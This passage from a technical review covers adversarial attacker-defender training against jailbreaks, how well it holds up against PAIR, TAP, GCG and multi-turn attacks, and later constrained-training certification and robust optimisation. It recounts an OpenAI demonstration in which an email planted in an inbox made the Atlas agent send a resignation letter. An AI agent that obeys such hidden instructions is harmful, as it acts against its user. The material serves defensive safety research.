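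Training the attacker as well as the defender mainly reduced needless refusals. With a frozen attacker that had already learned the 20 styles, the 7B defender gave fewer harmful answers on WildJailbreak (12.7%, compared with 19.8% when both models were trained). But it answered only 81.2% of ordinary harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 94.5%, and its AlpacaEval win rate was ten points lower. On Llama, freezing the attacker reduced the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests answered from 95.6% to 68.0%. In AdvGame, by contrast, freezing the attacker led to more harmful answers, possibly because that attacker had learned only the output format.

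The attacker's starting point also affects the variety of its attacks. An attacker that began as an ordinary chat model gradually concentrated on a few tactics, even though its opponent kept learning. The prepared attacker used a broader mix and combined tactics in ways that didn't appear in its examples. Wen and colleagues caution that varied attacks aren't necessarily effective, so they also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on, then the defender caught up and the results levelled off.

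They interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium, but the attacker may instead have stopped finding new attacks. Against the finished defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and an untrained Qwen model 10.5%. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, the trained attacker succeeded more often, 58.0% of the time compared with 37.3%. The defender had evidently adapted to its own training partner, so that attacker's failures are weak evidence of how the defender would do against others.

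### Attacks unseen in training

A stricter test uses attack methods that were not used in training. In PAIR and TAP, a language model revises its attack prompt after each failure. GCG uses the target model's gradients to find strings of characters, often unreadable, to add to the prompt. The table gives attack success rates in percent against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench requests. The new system is AdvGame in the first three rows and MAGIC in the last three.

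| Attack and testers | Before | Self-RedTeam | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Paulus and colleagues | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP, Paulus and colleagues | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG, Paulus and colleagues | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| PAIR, Wen and colleagues | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP, Wen and colleagues | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| GCG, Wen and colleagues | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |

All three systems provide some protection against attacks that were not part of their training. AdvGame lowers the success rates of PAIR and TAP the most, but the two groups ran these attacks with different settings, and neither compared AdvGame with MAGIC. AdvGame helps less against GCG, as expected, because the attacker used in AdvGame's training writes only readable text.

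Longer conversations remain a serious weakness. The X-Teaming attack spreads a harmful request over several turns. When Wen and colleagues allowed ten such attempts per request, at least one succeeded for 94.9% of requests before training, 89.9% after training with Self-RedTeam and 85.4% after training with MAGIC.

### How much the judge matters

Liu and colleagues argue that their gains are not specific to the judge used in training. They point to improvements under other judges and to a second version of Self-RedTeam, trained with Qwen3Guard, that also did well when WildGuard judged it.

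Tests by the other two groups only partly support this. All three groups measured a large improvement for the 7B Qwen model on WildJailbreak, from 86.4% to 48.9% with WildGuard, 69.6% to 41.1% with GPT-4o, and 70.1% to 44.2% with Qwen3Guard. On DAN, however, Liu and colleagues measured a drop from 39.0% to 22.2%, while the others found almost no change (36.3% before and after with GPT-4o, and 32.7% to 32.3% with Qwen3Guard). The other groups used the publicly released model, which may differ from the one in the latest paper.

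MAGIC's results also depend on the judge. On the 320 plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of the original Qwen2.5-7B's answers harmful, and GPT-4o rated 25.6% harmful. After MAGIC training, the figures were 1.9% and 13.4%. Qwen3Guard was also the training judge, so the defender may have learned to give answers that this judge in particular rates harmless. That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam, which was trained with WildGuard, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% rated harmful by Qwen3Guard and 19.4% by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues consider GPT-4o the more rigorous of the two judges.

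### Automated attackers in a commercial product

OpenAI has used a trained attacker on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode in which the model reads pages, clicks and types for the user. The main threat to the agent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent obeys them instead of the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to find such injections before criminals do.

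When the attacker finds a promising injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks that still succeed, according to statements quoted by ITPro. This resembles the reweighting in group DRO. The attacker can also steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, far longer than the exchanges in the three research systems.

eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the hidden instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent directly against attacks of this kind. Success is easier to judge here than in a chat, since the agent either sends the letter or doesn't. But one demonstration can't establish how often such attacks work, before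 or after the update.

OpenAI doesn't expect this training to end prompt injection, which it compares to scams and calls "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It also acknowledges that agent mode gives attackers more to target. It says it aims to find and fix new attacks quickly, a more modest goal than the theorem's safety against every prompt.

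## Limits met in training and broken on new data

A training run can enforce a limit only on the examples it has, so a model that met the limit in training may break it on new examples from users, even when those come from the same source as the training examples. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in classifiers with fairness limits. Ramirez and colleagues list the resulting method among the few that target the problem directly.

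Models can meet a limit in training and break it on new data because of selection. Suppose 100 classifiers each violate a requirement in 5% of cases, and an engineer checks them all on the same 200 examples. They will average 10 violations, but if their errors are unrelated, the one with the fewest violations will typically show three or four and seem to meet a limit of 2%. Gradient descent searches through far more than 100 models and favours those that look good on the training examples.

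### Separate data for the multiplier

The remedy is to give the two players different data. The engineer splits the training examples in half. One player adjusts the model to increase R(π) − λC(π), with both terms measured on the first half. The opponent sets λ using the second half:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C_held-out(π) − d))

A model may fit its half of the data so closely that it no longer violates the constraints there. It still violates them on the other half, so λ keeps rising. The multipliers can also overfit, but the risk is smaller because there are only m of them for m constraints, while a network may have millions of weights.

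If all losses lie between 0 and 1, Cotter and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cost on new data differs from the cost on n held-out examples by less than

√((m·log(10/ε) + log(2m/δ)) / (2n))

where ε is the precision with which training solves the game. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula. But the guarantee is loose. With 1,000 held-out examples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it allows a gap of 7 percentage points for one constraint and 17 for eight.

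The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary training. The two players use different data, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the proof uses a modified game whose solution is a random choice among several models. The proof also requires either a procedure that finds a nearly optimal model for any multipliers or strongly convex losses, and neural network training meets neither condition.

The experiments used simpler algorithms without a guarantee. The table gives results with ordinary Lagrange multipliers, averaged over 100 random splits. The excess is the number of percentage points by which the classifier breaks its worst constraint, and a negative excess means that it meets every constraint. The task in Communities and Crime is to predict which areas have high crime, in Adult to predict income, and in COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The business task is to decide whether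 two listings describe the same company.

| Dataset | Excess on new data, no limits | Excess on training data, one dataset | Excess on new data, one dataset | Excess on new data, split | Error on new data, one dataset (%) | Error on new data, split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 30.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 18.1 | 19.5 |
| Business listings | 27.8 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
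| Adult | 7.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | −0.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 34.9 | 37.8 |

Even without a split, constraints removed most of the excess on the first three datasets. On COMPAS, however, a network trained without the limits exceeded them by only 0.4 points on its training data, so an opponent that saw only those data had almost nothing to correct. Group DRO has the same problem with networks that fit all their training images. The split reduced the excess on COMPAS from 2.9 points to 0.6 but raised the error rate by 2.9 points, probably in part because the model trained on half as many examples.

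The split made no difference for the business listings. That task has 19 constraints, most of which apply to a single country, so the held-out half may contain too few examples for each constraint. In simulations, the split helped the largest networks most, which is consistent with larger networks overfitting more.

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2022), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, reformulate the constraint instead of changing the data. A model that meets the new constraint on the sample also meets the original limit in expectation, with a probability the engineer chooses.

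### Pruned networks

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, found a much larger gap between results on training and test data. They studied pruning, which means removing most of a network's connections so that it can run on a small device. Pruning often reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others, so they required that no group's loss of accuracy exceed the overall loss by more than 2 percentage points.

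One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with each class as a group and 92.5% of the network's connections removed. The worst class's loss exceeded the overall loss by 1.6 points on the training images, which was within the limit, but by 13.8 points on the test images. Fine-tuning without constraints gave gaps of 3.0 and 14.3 points, so the constraints narrowed the gap on test images by only 0.5 points.

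The constrained network labelled 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 64.8% of the test images. As with COMPAS, little in the training data could change the multipliers, which the method computes from the same images that train the network. Chance also contributes, because each class has only 100 test images and the worst of 100 classes would look bad even if pruning affected every class equally.

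On FairFace, a set of face photographs, the worst group's excess was 1.8 points in training and 2.0 on test images. Both were within the limit, but ordinary fine-tuning without the limit reached 2.1 on the test images.

### What a finite sample can certify

A developer can also test the finished model on prompts that played no part in training. Suppose the limit is a 3% rate of harmful answers, and the model gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 such prompts. The observed rate is 2%, but a different 1,000 prompts might have given a higher one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the true rate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of prompts,

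true rate ≤ observed rate + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the added term is 3.9 percentage points, so the upper bound is 5.9%, almost twice the limit. Reducing the added term to one percentage point takes about 15,000 prompts at the same observed rate.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds for any cost between 0 and 1, however the values are distributed. If each answer is either harmful or not, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 2.9%, so the original 1,000 prompts are just enough. With one more harmful answer, the model would have failed. A model with a true rate of 2% passes this test only about 56% of the time. Rarer harms need far more data: showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a single harmful answer.

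These bounds assume that nobody used the test prompts to choose the model. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases the best, its test result will again look too good. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee but raises the Hoeffding term from 3.9 points to 5.5. For the same reason, the half of the data used to set the multipliers can't also serve as the final test. Cotter and colleagues kept a third set for that.

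### A safety test before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical test into RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains a language model on the rest, and then tests the model on the reserved prompts. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer might keep using the old one.

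A model that only just met the limit in training would often fail this test. Training therefore uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a stricter, pessimistic constraint:

mean(c) + K · std(c) ≤ d

K depends on the desired confidence, the batch size and the number of reserved prompts. With 90% confidence, batches of 64 and 4,000 reserved prompts, the published formula gives K = 0.69. Costs with a standard deviation of 5 must then average 3.4 below the limit. Dai and colleagues set a similar margin of 3 by hand in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

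HC-RLHF's safety test uses Student's t-test, which gives a tighter upper bound than Hoeffding's inequality but assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. HC-RLHF can return an unsafe model only if the upper bound falls below the true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ. This limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe model, but not what fraction of the models that pass are unsafe. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, almost 10% of them would pass at δ = 0.1, and all of those would be unsafe.

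Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it never returned an unsafe model. Zero failures in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so this result only just supports the promised limit of 10%. Every candidate model passed the safety test, so the runs also don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

Another experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested five limits, with one run each. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on new prompts but missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, though Safe RLHF might have too with a margin. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. For helpfulness, the figures were 55 and 30.

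The certificate is only as reliable as the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so an average cost below zero doesn't mean that most answers are safe. The limit also applies only to the average, as it does in Safe RLHF.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may change, for example when people rephrase requests to avoid detection. Such a change can push a model's harm rate above the limit set in training, as happened with Han's calibrated model on the unfamiliar HADES attacks.

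### An opponent that changes the environment

For a robot, the floor, the load or the wear on its joints may change. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, a second opponent picks the environment P from an ambiguity set U, and the policy must meet the limit in all of them:

maximize min over P in U of R_P(π), subject to max over P in U of C_P(π) ≤ d

Suppose a wet floor raises the warehouse robot's contacts to 8 an hour on the short route and 1.5 on the long one. The old policy, which takes the short route on a quarter of trips, then averages 3.1 contacts an hour, above the limit of 2. If p is the share of trips on the short route, meeting the limit on both floors requires 1.5 + 6.5p ≤ 2, so the robot may take the short route on only one trip in 13. On a dry floor, it then makes 6.3 deliveries an hour instead of 7.

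*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Lagrangian method can get stuck when a policy is judged by its worst case over several environments. With a single environment, R(π) − λC(π) is itself an expected reward, with r − λc at each step, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize it. With several environments, the worst one for reward may not be the worst one for cost. The Lagrangian then combines a reward from one environment with a cost from another, and it can have a false optimum, where no small change to the policy helps even though a better policy exists.

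Kitamura and colleagues construct an example in which training can get stuck with only two environments. Changing some of the policy's actions improves the objective in one environment but raises the cost in the other. These effects cancel so that no small change improves the Lagrangian, though switching every action would. The resulting loss in the Lagrangian is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.99 this is 18.6, on a scale where a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 100. Training can get stuck this way even at the best value of the multiplier λ.

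A method that avoided such traps could still fail, because the order of moves can matter. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a two-state example in which max-min and min-max differ. One action keeps the system in the first state, and the other moves it to the second with a probability that the opponent can vary within a range.

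Paternain and colleagues proved that the two values agree for a single environment. Their argument works because a policy that randomizes in each state can imitate a coin flip between two whole policies. With several environments, the randomization needed depends on the environment, so one policy may not work for all of them.

### The epigraph form and its withdrawn guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid adding reward and cost at all. Their epigraph form sets a target reward y and asks whether any policy can reach it within the limit. If R_U and C_U are the worst-case reward and cost, the answer is yes when

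min over π of max(y − R_U(π), C_U(π) − d) ≤ 0

Each training step reduces only the larger of the two terms, so their gradients can't cancel. An outer search then raises y if the answer is yes and lowers it if it is no.

In the original warehouse, where the floor is dry, the two terms are y − 6 − 4p and 4p − 1. For a target of y = 8 deliveries, the best the robot can do is p = 3/8, where both terms equal 0.5. Because they are above zero, the robot can't reach that target within the limit. It can reach a target of 6.5, since both terms are −0.25 at p = 3/16. The search converges to 7 deliveries and p = 1/4, the same solution found earlier with a multiplier.

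The paper originally claimed that this method always finds a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws the claim. The proof wrongly assumed that a player who must choose from a fixed list does as well as one who may also choose averages of the items on it. Suppose the first player wants a small product and must pick −1 or 1, and the second player then picks any number from −1 to 1 to make the product as large as possible. The product is always 1, but it would be 0 if the first player could pick 0, the average of −1 and 1.

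The erratum also cites a 2026 result by Kitamura and colleagues showing that finding a nearly optimal policy for these problems is NP-hard. This holds even when the opponent chooses separately for each state and action, which usually makes robust problems easier. There is therefore very unlikely to be an efficient method that always works. The epigraph form still prevents the two gradients from cancelling, but training can get stuck in other ways.

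To handle changing conditions, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, learn the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour and train the agent with particular attention to the worst outcomes. In a text-based navigation game, they report fewer violations after the danger zones moved. But a game with marked danger zones is much simpler than open-ended chat, where people disagree about what counts as dangerous.

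### More data, a wider set or a better measure

The right fix depends on why the limit fails. Suppose 95% of a chat model's prompts are plain requests, which it answers harmfully 1% of the time, and 5% are disguised requests, which it answers harmfully 21% of the time. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 2%, within a limit of 3%. With 1,000 test prompts, the developer can't be very sure of that figure, but more prompts of the same kind solve this problem.

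If the share of disguised requests later rises to 20%, the overall harm rate becomes 5%. Even a million test prompts in the old proportions would have shown a rate of 2%. A wider ambiguity set helps. If the opponent can raise the share of disguised requests to 20%, which takes a KL radius of 0.14, training has to bring the harm rate on those requests down to 11%, assuming the rate on other requests stays the same. But this protection doesn't cover shifts outside the set. If half of all requests were disguised, the overall rate would be 6% even after this training.

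Suppose the judge misses half of the harmful answers to disguised requests. The true rate for these requests is then 22% instead of the measured 11%, and the overall rate when they make up 20% of all requests is 5.2% instead of 3%. Testing more prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. A wider set of prompts may not help either, because the opponent looks for prompts with a high measured cost and so passes over those whose harmful answers the judge misses. People have to label a sample of answers to find such errors, and the sample must include answers to disguised requests, since a judge can be accurate on plain requests and still fail on disguised ones.
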